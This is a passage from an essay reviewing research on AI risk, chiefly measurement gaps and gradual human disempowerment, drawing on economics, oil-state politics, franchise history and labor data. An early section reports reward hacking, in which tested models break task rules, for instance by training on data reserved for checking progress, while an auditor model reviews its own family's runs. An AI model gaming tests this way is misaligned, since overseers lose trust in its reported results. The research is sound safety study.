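Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model (also called a reward model), the proxy used in training, has the same bias. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invite disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used a preference model to select the answers it scored highest. Selecting from more answers barely changed the share of disempowering ones. That is a better result than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would suggest, but the preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favor helpful,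 honest and harmless answers, didn't correct the problem either.

### Cheating on tests

A model can also raise its score by breaking the rules of a test, which researchers call reward hacking. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) looked for this in eight AI research tasks. In each task, the tested model proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second model, the same for every model tested, writes and runs the code. The final score comes from test data that the tested model never sees. After every run, an auditing agent read the transcripts and logs to find scores obtained in ways the task forbids.

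The auditor found no cheating in the final submissions of Anthropic's Opus 5.5, Opus 5.0 and Fable 5.1 or of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Among the submissions that broke the rules, the most common violation was training on data reserved for checking progress. In a variant where Opus 4.8 did all the work itself, it broke the rules in 1 of 48 runs.

Jaffe and Sherburn attribute these encouraging numbers partly to their own precautions. They designed the prompts and tasks to leave little room for cheating, tried to break the tasks, and spent about 30 hours on each one. The result fits the optimistic argument from George Dantzig's diet, since people who know what a bad solution looks like can rule it out. It is weaker evidence about ordinary work, where few employers spend 30 hours on a task before handing it over. The auditor also ran on Opus 5.5, one of the models it audited. People confirmed the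 violations it flagged, but a trick it missed could have gone unnoticed.

### Whether AI favors what people can score

Christiano's argument depends on AI improving faster at easily measured tasks than at others, not just on the existence of bad proxies. Mathematics fits this pattern well. AI systems have proved major open conjectures, with proofs that a computer can check line by line. Someone still has to make sure that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant, but after that, passing the computer's check is nearly the whole goal, and a system can try a huge number of ideas without anyone having to judge them.

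*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) seems to support the same conclusion. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and it drops to 1.4 if the analysis includes models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

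This finding fits Christiano's premise but doesn't really test it. Much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and Lorica notes that it's unclear how well the result applies to more complex work. A proper test would need an equally good measure of progress on tasks without clear answers, but if such a measure existed, those tasks would no longer be hard to measure. In another METR study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) point out that even research skills are becoming difficult to track.

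Opus 5.5 outdid human experts on TasteVal, which tests skill at choosing which experiments to run. This skill seems hard to measure because so much of it is judgment. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among the best models, this ratio has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final results, regardless of computing time, has improved much more slowly.

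TasteVal is only a partial counterexample, because its tasks are deliberately easy to score. A model usually gets feedback on a submission within ten minutes. Even if the skill is hard to describe, its results are easy to check here, so Christiano would expect trial and error to do well. The tasks also leave out deciding which problems are worth solving, which is another part of research judgment.

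Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four of the tasks. The models were told that there was a score but not how it worked. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the experts could see their scores.

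Taken at face value, these numbers mean that a model loses at least half its efficiency without the score, as one would expect from Christiano's contrast between the two kinds of task. But he also expected the gap between them to widen, and here it didn't. Opus 5.0 was 8 times as efficient as Opus 4.5 with the score and about 9 times as efficient without it. One reason may be that the newer model made better proxies for the score. It often looked for public data that resembled what it thought the hidden test contained, while Opus 4.5 mostly tested itself on part of its own training data, which was often a poor guide.

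Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, got a result more favorable to Christiano, on tasks that nobody can score by running an experiment. They showed models pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which one experienced researchers would prefer. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for agreement among humans. Even the human figure came after the researchers had discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the benchmark relies on judgments in which they had strong confidence.

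The model was clearly worse at predicting the experts' preferences, but less clearly worse at judging research, since the proposals that experts like may not be the ones that would succeed. A model with better judgment than the experts would lose points wherever it disagreed with them. People testing whether AI is falling behind on hard-to-measure work also have to rely on a proxy, in this case expert preferences.

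### From one system to a society

Sharma and colleagues calculate that, even at Claude's low rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. They also found that moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users rated, but they could not say why. New models may have contributed, users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or a different group of users may have started leaving ratings.

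Scaling up from individual conversations doesn't show the effect on society, though. If 76,000 people each come away with a different false belief, the main harm may be to them and their families, but if they all come away with the same one, it could swing an election. The study looked at each conversation separately, so it can't show whether people tend to come away with the same false beliefs or different ones, or how often friends, newspapers and doctors correct them.

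None of these studies shows that a society's corrections eventually stop working, which is the part of Christiano's prediction that makes the problem a catastrophe rather than a nuisance. Gao and colleagues kept their proxy fixed. El and Zou's simulated customers never learned that a pitch had misled them, and Jaffe and Sherburn understood the tasks on which they were trying to prevent cheating. A test of this prediction would have to run for many rounds, with customers who stop buying, regulators who change the rules and AI systems that take over more of the checking each round. If the people in the test could still catch the failures near the end, that would be a good reason to doubt Part I.

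## How needing people keeps institutions responsive, and how AI could end that need

The measurement gap begins when a score mistakenly rewards something people don't want, but the loss of dependence can happen without such an error. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that economies, states and cultures broadly produce what people want, though nothing guarantees that they will. It argues that explicit control and implicit alignment (the effect of needing people) keep them doing so, and that both weaken as these institutions come to rely on people less.

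Implicit alignment is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a large economy or state that worked without people. Ministers have explicit control over a tax office, for example, because they can give it instructions. But its staff also have parents who pay taxes and neighbors who ask questions, so an order to seize the savings of everyone who voted for the opposition would probably leak within hours. The staff's reluctance is a side effect of having to employ people, not a safeguard that anyone designed.

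Explicit control and implicit alignment overlap because both can depend on institutions needing people. A strike is a deliberate act, but it only works if the employer needs the strikers. Shoppers can influence companies only with money, which most of them earn by working. According to this argument, explicit control would therefore weaken too if AI replaced human workers.

Voting is the hardest case for this argument. *How to Count AIs* (2026), discussing legal status for AI agents, responds to the worry about gradual disempowerment by noting that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. The right to vote doesn't legally depend on having a job, and retired people vote in large numbers. But an election only removes a government if officials carry out the result and soldiers refuse to help the loser stay in power. Automation could leave the legal right to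 vote intact but remove some of the human cooperation that enforces it.

### The economy

Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the economic version with coffee. People who want coffee pay for it, so farmers grow it, shippers carry it and cafés open, without anyone planning the whole chain. Most of those customers earned their money by doing work that others would pay for. Earning and spending together give ordinary people a say in what the economy makes. They also have some say as workers, because they can turn down a job they find repugnant or report a fraud.

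AI could replace people in the earning half of this arrangement, along with many of the managers and investors who make decisions in between. A company that keeps expensive staff when its competitors don't will lose business. Companies can also copy a trained AI system far faster than anyone can train another accountant, and regulators act more slowly still. The expectation of automation may add to the pressure, because people become less competitive sooner if students and governments stop investing in skills they think will soon be worthless.

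AI that was only software would still leave people a good deal of physical work. *Embodied AI* (2025), a policy paper on robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, predicts that these machines will take over much of that work. It warns that employers would then rely less on human workers and respond less to their needs.

The need for human workers might not decline smoothly. In the model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), companies that combine people and machines gradually reduce the human share as AI improves. But if the industry has split into companies that use only machines and companies that employ only people, a small improvement in AI can eliminate all the human-only companies at once. An economy could go through the gradual phase first and then the sudden one, so a slow rise in unemployment would be a poor guide to how long people will still be needed.

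*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) describes one way people could lose their importance to the economy and stay well off. It assumes that AI can do every kind of valuable work given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. Some work is a bottleneck, meaning that the economy can't keep growing without more and more of it. Energy production is a likely example. Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, perhaps with people working alongside them. Other work, such as live performance, may be left to people. People still earn wages, but no more than it would cost to run computers that could do the same job.

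In the simplest version, where all work is a bottleneck, total output becomes

Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is the amount of computing power, H is the amount that it would take to replace all human workers, and A is the output from one unit of computing. As Q grows, labor's share of income shrinks toward zero. Total wages, however, end up no lower than they were before AI. Restrepo's argument is that workers could always set up a zone without AI and go on producing what they used to, so an efficient economy must pay them at least that much as a group.

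The plus sign in the formula weakens workers' bargaining power. In a common textbook model of today's economy, labor and machines multiply, so without labor there is no output and the owners of the machines get nothing. In Restrepo's formula, if A is 1, Q is 540 and H is 60, output is 600, of which workers earn 60 and the owners of the computers earn 540. If every worker stays home, output falls to 540, and the owners still earn 540. Wages can therefore hold up even as the owners lose their reason to care whether anyone comes to work. Restrepo remarks that "we would not be missed" in the economy he describes, whereas today's economy would collapse if half of all people stopped working.

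That would be relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but have almost no economic influence. Disempowerment becomes absolute only if people can no longer afford something they need. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how this could happen even with the economy growing by 25% a year or more. If AI workers multiply faster than factories and infrastructure, labor becomes abundant relative to the resources it works with, and wages could fall below what a person needs to live on.

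The two forecasts conflict mainly over scarcity. Restrepo acknowledges that the zone without AI no longer protects wages if it has to compete with the AI economy for land or energy, though he expects AI to increase the supply of such things as well. Duvenaud, one of the co-authors of the 2025 paper, thinks both outcomes could come true in turn. In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he described a long period in which people enjoy luxury apartments while the machine economy doubles and doubles again. The frightening phase starts when some basic resource runs short and people have to outbid machines for it. He called the story of how people fail to keep even a small share one of its "fuzzier parts", and that seems fair. (Income from owning capital is a possible defense, but a separate question.)

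### The state

A government needs money, force and administration, and it has always had to get all three from people. It taxes their work, recruits them as soldiers and police officers, and relies on clerks and judges to turn its decisions into permits, pensions and prison sentences. All of these people can refuse. A president who wants troops to fire on a crowd needs thousands of soldiers willing to do it, some of whom may have relatives there.

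Duvenaud told Wiblin that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because those states needed them. He argued that countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power ended up with more productive economies and better armies, so liberal democracy spread more through competition than through moral progress. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. Oil states are one place to test this historical claim.

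AI could replace people's contributions as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, a state that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to ensure its citizens are represented. Replacing soldiers with drones would remove a check on repression, since soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. An automated benefits office will apply an unjust rule as promptly as a just one, unless somebody has built it to object.

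Much of the pressure to adopt these systems would come from ordinary motives that are hard to object to individually. Citizens want their passports in a day instead of six weeks. Defense ministries fear that a rival's automated forces will react faster than their own. Politicians who use AI advisers will probably write better policy, and Duvenaud expects voters to feel better represented for a while.

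Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, tries to rank the dangers and finds that large-scale automation of labor, and the inequality it may bring, threatens democracies most. Automated militaries and cheaper repression contribute by helping autocrats. This ranking suggests that even a useful law against autonomous weapons would not address most of the problem.

Under relative disempowerment in politics, a country might still look well run, with elections on schedule and trains on time, but AI systems draft laws that no human fully understands. Duvenaud imagines candidates who all promise that no AI will take anyone's job, then find once in office that they have no workable way to slow automation. Voters replace them with other candidates who have the same problem. In absolute disempowerment, the state stops protecting people's safety, property or access to food, and people can no longer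 make it resume.

### Culture

Beliefs, customs and stories also depend on people, because until recently only people invented them and passed them on. A practice that ruins its followers, such as a sect's ban on eating, tends to die out with them.

Customs need living people to carry them on, but this protects people less than a vote or a strike does. A custom that quickly destroys a community dies out with it, while one that only makes the community miserable can last. Dueling and many worse customs survived for centuries because enough of the people who practiced them lived to teach their children.

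AI can now write songs, recommend them and discuss them with listeners. It can also stand in for teachers and friends. People adopt it because it is cheap, adapts to their tastes and is available at any hour, and a media company that insists on human writers has to compete with others that don't. If this goes far enough, ideas could spread from one AI system to another without passing through people. Ideas that harm people would then be more likely to survive, because they would no longer need people to spread them.

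In a mild version, people have more and better entertainment than ever, but machines make and select nearly all of it, and people have little influence over what their society finds admirable or shameful. In Duvenaud's example of the severe version, a family lives happily on an acre of land. The surrounding culture comes to see this as "criminally decadent", because the energy it takes could support perhaps millions of virtual beings whom the culture considers morally superior. The family loses its land because the prevailing idea of fairness no longer favors people.

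Of the three domains, the argument is most speculative for culture. Somebody has to pay for the electricity that computers use, and as long as people do, they can stop funding a machine culture they dislike. People would probably have to lose much of their control over the economy or the state before they could lose control of culture entirely.

### How the domains weaken one another

The argument would be less worrying if only one domain could fail at a time. People who have lost influence in one part of life have often used their influence in another to win some of it back. If workers lost their bargaining power, the country could vote to tax the companies that replaced them. If the government stopped responding to voters, people could boycott, publish and organize.

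Kulveit and colleagues expect this to get harder because the same pressures affect all three domains. Suppose voters want a law that reserves certain jobs for people. Companies that would profit from automating those jobs have an incentive to lobby against the law and persuade the public that it is foolish, and each job they automate in the meantime gives them more money to do this. If the law fails, they profit further and can spend more to oppose the next proposal.

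The loss of dependence on people can then spread from the state to culture. A government that no longer depends on income tax has less reason to fear its citizens, and AI gives it new ways to watch them and influence what they believe. This makes it harder for people to find out that others share their complaints. Cultural changes also affect the state and the economy in turn. People who come to trust an AI adviser more than their colleagues, or who think of an AI companion as a friend, may vote against restrictions on either and may not want human workers back.

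The same connections between domains that spread a loss of influence could also spread a recovery. A strong labor movement, for example, can change the law, the law can protect newspapers, and newspapers can expose companies. The pessimistic conclusion follows only if the companies and officials who gain from automation can turn their gains into more influence faster than everyone else can organize against them. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect this, but they don't estimate either speed.

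### A bargain in which nobody mismeasures anything

Suppose a country produces 100 units of output a year, and its rulers control all of it. The people want a concession, such as independent courts and decent pensions, that would use 20 of those units each year. If the rulers refuse, the people will withhold their work until the rulers agree.

Suppose the rulers receive output worth 100 a year, a strike would cost them 60, and meeting the workers' demands would cost them 20. Refusing leaves them with 40 and conceding leaves them with 80, so they concede. If AI then takes over most of the work and output stays at 100, a strike would cost only 10. The rulers now refuse, because refusing leaves them with 90 and conceding still leaves them with 80.

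The rulers in this case know exactly how much harm their refusal does, so there is no measurement gap, and every AI system in the country does what its owner asks.

The rulers stop conceding once a strike is worth less than 20. If the strike is worth 60 at first and automation reduces that by 5 a year, the rulers still concede in the seventh year, break even in the eighth and refuse in the ninth. Someone who judged the people's position by how well the rulers treated them would see no decline for seven years, even though the people would have lost most of their bargaining power by then.

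The threat of a strike can also work without a strike taking place. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a theory of why capitalism survives its crises, finds the same for revolution. In its model, the elite redistributes just enough to make revolt not worthwhile, so revolts never happen, but the possibility of one still shapes policy. The paper counts Russia before 1917, where the autocracy refused such concessions, among the cases that don't fit its assumptions.

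The example relies on several assumptions that real workers would envy:

- The strike is complete. At 60, the rulers give way once more than a third of the work stops. At 25, it takes more than four-fifths, and at 10 even a total strike fails. Bargaining power can therefore run out in practice well before it does on paper.
- The threat is credible. The strikers can feed themselves for as long as the rulers hold out, and the rulers can't force them back to work.
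- The 60 and the 10 are what the rulers lose after subtracting any wages they save. In Restrepo's simplest case, this figure is zero for the owners of the computers, whatever the workers used to earn.
- The rulers care only about their own share. If they valued the people's welfare enough to count the concession as worth 15 to themselves, its net cost would be 5, and they would concede even in the automated economy.
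- The people have no other threat, such as revolt.

If the economy grows, a fixed package of rights might survive automation for longer than a fixed share of the wealth. If output rises to 1,000 and a strike still reduces it by 60, the rulers will keep making a concession that still takes 20. They won't agree to one that takes a fifth of output, because that is now 200, more than they would lose to the strike.

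### Whether people would put up a fight

In the account so far, people have put up little resistance. Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, considers this the main flaw in gradual scenarios, including the 2025 paper and a related one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. He argues that they include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it down. In his view, they describe technology acting on a passive society, and so leave out conflict, organized resistance and the possibility of reversal.

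Jedlička can point to many cases of workers resisting new technology. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm laborers attacked threshing machines during the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks resistance could be stronger this time, because AI threatens highly skilled people who may be better at organizing. He also expects countries to go different ways instead of sliding together, because the European Union has stronger worker protections than the United States, and China's government has tighter control over its companies.

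His most original point is that people can react before AI replaces them. If enough of them believe that it soon will, they may force a sudden political change, which he calls a "social singularity", while the technology is still some way off. A widely believed prediction of disempowerment could therefore help prevent it.

Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, so it is a little too strong to say they describe a purely passive public. They ask whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it, and answer that people may well notice, but any means of resistance will already have lost some of its force, for the reasons above. Companies or governments that hold back lose out to those that don't. If people revolt, the state may have automated security forces and so not need anyone's sympathy.

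Duvenaud gives a grimmer version of this answer in his interview. Wiblin pointed out that people in Duvenaud's story lose political power even though they have more free time than ever to make trouble. Duvenaud replied that this free time is why governments would crack down. States can tolerate civil disobedience today because most people have to be at work on Monday. If 30 or 40% of the population had nothing but time, he thinks, a state that let them all protest as effectively as people can now would collapse. It would also have lost an old reason for restraint, the need to let workers move about freely to do their jobs.

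He also expects people who live on state payments to have trouble uniting. If the total paid out is fixed, one group can gain money only if another loses it, so each has a reason to argue that the other's way of life deserves less. He concedes that this stops being true if they can persuade the government to increase the total.

Jedlička could answer these stories with others, so a formal model that includes resistance from the start is more useful. *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) models a state that acts only for the owners of capital and faces workers who may revolt. A worker gains from revolting only if enough others join, and revolt becomes more likely as capital income grows relative to wages. If the revolt succeeds, the owners lose everything.

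At first the model supports Jedlička. Suppose the state can limit automation but has no other way to protect itself. If w is total wages, k is total capital income and β measures how strong the threat of revolt is, the regime survives with probability w/(βk). The owners' expected income is this probability multiplied by k, which equals w/β. A state that cares only about the owners' income will therefore choose the level of automation that maximizes total wages. This is the negative feedback that Jedlička says gradual scenarios leave out, and it comes from fear of revolt alone. It has precedents, such as the Roman emperor Vespasian, who is said to have rewarded an engineer for a cheap way to move heavy columns but declined to use it so that the poor would still have work.

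The result changes when the state has other options. It can tax incomes and spend the money on public goods that workers would lose by revolting, but as capital accumulates and automation advances, it has to raise the tax rate toward 50%. Or it can pay for repression, which costs a fixed share of output however unequal society becomes. In the long run, it chooses repression unless repression is very expensive or the threat of revolt is very weak. In one of the model's numerical examples, repression takes 65% of output and still leaves a 5% risk of a successful revolt, yet the state eventually switches to it. Allowing companies to invent new jobs for people doesn't change the point at which the state switches. In a version that starts with a democracy, the owners of capital eventually prefer to overthrow it if it can tax them heavily enough.

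One result is that the state can buy off a weak threat of revolt with small concessions, but a stronger threat makes repression more attractive. A more militant movement might therefore get a worse response.

The model has limits as an answer to Jedlička. Owners of capital rarely act as one, and most governments have other people to please. More importantly, the model treats the cost and success of repression as fixed, but both depend on whether soldiers and police officers obey. As long as people do those jobs, repression could fail when rulers most need it. Acemoglu and colleagues note that AI could make repression cheaper, which would strengthen their conclusion, but that again depends on which jobs are automated first. A state that automates office work before policing will still rely on human officers to control angry crowds.

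Jedlička is right that the path is unlikely to be smooth, and the 2025 paper's account of failed resistance doesn't show that resistance must fail everywhere. But he concedes that the direct impact of the early machine-breakers was often short-lived, that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades, and that some paths may still end in the kind of disempowerment that the gradual scenarios describe. He doesn't specify when resistance would win. His objection gives much more reason to doubt that the forecast is certain or the path smooth than to doubt the mechanism, since a revolt that fails because the rulers no longer need anyone is an example of the loss of dependence.

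The 2023 strike also shows why his point about timing matters. Screenwriters could pressure studios because the studios needed scripts. A strike over automation is strongest before the automation arrives, so people who react early, as Jedlička expects, have far more bargaining power than people who wait for proof. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson asks whether society couldn't respond to these problems as they emerge. He contrasts them with AI takeovers and AI-enabled coups, where it may be too late by the time the danger is apparent. In the bargaining example, a response would still work in the seventh year but not in the ninth, although life under the rulers looks the same until then.

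Concessions that people win early may not last once their bargaining power declines. Rulers who promise pensions when they would lose 60 from a strike can cancel them when they would lose only 10. People would therefore need to use their early strength to obtain something that rulers can't easily take back, such as a veto over the automation of the police.

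## What history and labor data show about needing people

Slavery is an obvious counterexample to Duvenaud's claim that being needed protects people. Plantation owners in the American South depended on enslaved workers for most of their income, and they used violence to stop those workers from withholding their labor. In the Gulf monarchies today, migrants do much of the work but have almost no political rights, partly because an employer can send home anyone who complains. Being needed seems to give people influence only when they can refuse to supply what others need. The most-studied test of this narrower claim is what happens to governments that can fund themselves with oil revenue.

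### Governments that live on oil

Oil gives a government money it doesn't have to collect from its citizens. If governments respond to people because they need tax revenue, oil should make them less responsive. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested this with data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He used fuel exports as a share of GDP to predict how democratic a country would be five years later, on a scale from 0 to 10. He adjusted for the country's earlier score, its income, its Muslim population, its membership in the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the year. A one-standard-deviation rise in oil dependence lowered the predicted score by 0.49 points. For a country as dependent as Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995, the predicted loss was 1.5 points.

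Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but food exports went with slightly more democracy. The comparison can't show whether workers or revenue made the difference. Farms employ far more people than mines or oil wells do for the same value of exports, which seems to support the theory, but profits from mines and wells also go mostly to the state, while farm exports mostly pay private sellers.

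Ross also reported, in a footnote, that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with itself over time. This is a serious problem, since Kuwait differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made such comparisons in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), using data from as far back as 1800. Among 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, they found 8 where democracy tended to fall as resource income rose, 19 where it tended to rise and 26 with no clear pattern. They also found no sign that oil hurts democracy in their main statistical model, which covered 163 countries.

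Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and argued that Haber and Menaldo were right only about the period before the 1970s. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and for decades after that a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits. Then governments nationalized the industry. By one estimate, their share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Oil producers became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries between 1940 and 1980, but less than half as often after 1980.

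Andersen and Ross also objected to using a country's own past as the only comparison. The oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, which is why so few of them seemed to suffer from a resource curse. But they were falling behind countries without much oil, which were becoming democratic much faster.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. An increase of one standard deviation in oil income (about $2,600 per person) lowers democracy over five years by 1 point on a 100-point scale if the effect begins after 1980, and by 4.7 points if it begins after 1984. (Ross's 2001 estimate would be 4.9 points on this scale, though he measured oil differently.) Andersen and Ross concede that they can't prove nationalization caused the change, because the records of nationalization aren't reliable enough.

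Later work has not settled the dispute. In 2017, Lall reanalyzed the data after filling in missing observations statistically, and his results support Andersen and Ross. In *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (2013), Ahmadov combined the existing studies and found a negative link between oil and democracy overall, though it varied a good deal between regions and kinds of institutions. But in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent found no robust long-run effect among 61 oil producers.

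Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, go further and argue that any curse is almost entirely confined to the Arabian Peninsula's monarchies. The smallest might never have survived as separate states without oil, so it makes little sense to ask how democratic they would have become without it. When Smith and Waldner correct for this, they find no curse. They note that Latin American producers have become democratic since the early 1980s, and that long-standing dictatorships in Mexico and Indonesia gave way to democracy despite their oil.

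If oil money frees a government from depending on its citizens, running out of oil should make it depend on them again. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) examines 36 countries whose production had peaked and then declined for at least ten years. Fifteen years after the peak, their democracy scores were about 9 percentage points higher relative to the trend among oil producers. For countries that peaked after 1980, the rise was about 13 points. Scores had not been rising relative to the trend before the peak, so the countries were unlikely to have been democratizing anyway. Ten years after the peak, government revenue had fallen by about 10% of GDP, and protests and competitive elections had become more common.

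This is better evidence than a comparison of Kuwait with Denmark, though Andersen and colleagues are cautious about the cause. A government that runs short of money may give way because it needs its taxpayers more, or because it has less to spend on soldiers and supporters.

These results are hard to apply to AI because one difference suggests that AI could weaken citizens more than oil has, and another suggests that it could weaken them less. Oil replaces citizens only as taxpayers. Even Saudi Arabia needs people to staff its police and ministries, so a state that had automated these as well would have less reason to listen to its citizens than any oil state has had. On the other hand, Andersen and Ross found that oil hindered democracy only once governments took the profits from the companies. AI profits now go mostly to companies, and a government would have to capture a large share of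 them before it could rely on them for revenue. The oil states also offer little support for the bleakest forecasts. Qatari citizens have almost no say in who governs them but are among the richest people in the world, so their disempowerment is relative rather than absolute.

### Why Norway is a weaker test than it looks

Norway discovered its first big oil field in 1969, long after it had given everyone the vote, and it remains one of the world's most democratic countries. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, give some reason to think that already being democratic helped. They compared each of 12 countries with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other countries that resembled it before its oil discoveries peaked. After the peak, democracy ended up 8% lower on average than in the synthetic controls, but India and Colombia, which were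 already quite democratic, showed no significant change.

Norway's wealth may have protected it too. In Ross's model, a discovery worth $10 billion a year lowers the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its income per person is $800, but by only 0.16 points if it is $8,000. Twelve countries are too few to separate the effect of strong institutions from that of wealth.

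More importantly, the Norwegian state never stopped depending on its people. It puts its oil money into a fund and spends only part of the fund each year. A 2022 report to the Norwegian government put the fund's contribution at about 20% of the budget. Norway's *The Revised National Budget* puts spending from the fund in 2026 at 12.6% of mainland GDP, which excludes oil and gas. According to Statistics Norway's *High and declining surplus*, total public spending was 61% of mainland GDP in 2025. Most public spending must therefore be funded from other sources, chiefly taxes.

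The state is also short of workers. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Long-term Perspectives on the Norwegian Economy 2024* (2024) projects 700,000 more people aged 67 and over in the next 40 years, while the number aged 20 to 66 stays about the same. It treats getting more people into jobs as essential to preserving the welfare state. Norway is therefore good evidence that established institutions can survive a windfall, but not that they could survive a government that didn't need its people, because Norway's government has always needed them.

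### Riots, armies and the right to vote

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that European elites gave poorer people the vote to avoid revolution. In their model, the poor can threaten a revolt only occasionally, such as in a bad year. A promise of more generous spending won't calm them, because the elite can break it once the danger has passed. Giving them the vote is more credible because it changes who makes later decisions. Their cases include Britain, where riots preceded the reforms of 1832 and 1867, and Germany, which adopted a fully democratic franchise during the revolution of 1918–19.

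Timing like this can't establish the cause. The Chartists, a mass movement for the vote in Britain in the 1830s and 1840s, won almost none of their demands at the time. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico (2004) explain the British reforms differently, arguing that much of the elite wanted a wider vote so that politicians would compete by offering public services such as sanitation instead of favors to a few.

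Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck came closer to isolating the effect of unrest in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015). They studied the machine-breaking Swing Riots, which began shortly before the 1831 election. Reformers won more support in places with more rioting nearby, and Aidt and Franck think they would probably not have won their majority without the riots. The rioters got nothing from the 1832 reform, which gave the vote mainly to middle-class men.

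The franchise studies are evidence that rulers respond to people who can frighten them, which is not quite the same as needing them. People whose work nobody needs could still riot, so the studies are mildly encouraging about unemployment. They are discouraging about automated police, which could make riots less of a threat to rulers.

Armies are a better test of need, because a government that relies on mass conscription can't fight without its people's cooperation. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, by Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage (2014), examines 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. It finds that railroads let governments move and supply enormous armies, and that precise long-range weapons later made them less useful. AI might similarly increase the need for other workers before reducing it.

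Mass armies brought concessions. Scheve and Stasavage found in *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010) that countries that mobilized for the First World War raised their top income tax rates much more than countries that did not. People argued that if poor families had to give their sons, rich families should at least give their money. The link between mass armies and voting rights is weaker. Several countries that fought widened the franchise during or just after the war, but so did Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden, which stayed neutral. Russia had conscripted men from all classes since 1874 but had not let them choose their government.

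The period after the need for soldiers declined is more reassuring. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away from the men it no longer needed as soldiers. Rights can evidently outlast one of the reasons for granting them by half a century or more. But both governments still needed those men as workers and taxpayers.

### What the labor share does and doesn't measure

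If AI is already making people less necessary, the effect could show up in pay. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes employee compensation (wages plus benefits) as a percentage of gross domestic income, the total income from producing the country's output. This share was 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026. The International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (December 2026) that 2026 was on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929.

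*Gradual Disempowerment* gives the US labor share as around 60%, a figure from the Penn World Table, an international dataset that counts part of self-employed people's earnings as labor income. The official compensation series leaves the self-employed out. In 2019, the first measure was about 60% and the second about 53%, so the difference in definitions accounts for around two-thirds of the ten-point drop that appears when the paper's figure is compared with a more recent official one. The paper also describes the share as stable for over a century, but the Penn World Table only starts in 1950.

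Roughly three-quarters of the decline in the official series since 1970 came before generative AI was in wide use. Compensation was about 58% of gross domestic income in 1970, 56 or 57% in 2000, and 51 or 52% in 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Economists have attributed the earlier decline to foreign competition, weaker unions, dominant companies and older kinds of automation, but they disagree about how much each contributed.

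The remaining drop of about two points in four years is fast by comparison. AI may well be partly responsible, though not necessarily because it is replacing workers. If heavy spending on chips raises chipmakers' profits, labor's share falls even if every worker keeps the same job at the same pay.

Even a perfect measure of labor's share of income wouldn't show how much bargaining power workers have. If that share were 50%, a complete strike would stop all output in the textbook economy but only half of it in Restrepo's simplest case, yet the statistics for the two economies would look identical before the strike.

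Employment records give more direct evidence. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, 2025) used data from ADP, a large American payroll company, to study workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service. Their employment fell by 13% relative to less exposed work, or 16% in a later version of the paper, while older workers in the same occupations did not see a similar fall. This could be an early sign that companies no longer need beginners. But some technology companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic, and the effects of that are hard to remove completely from the data.

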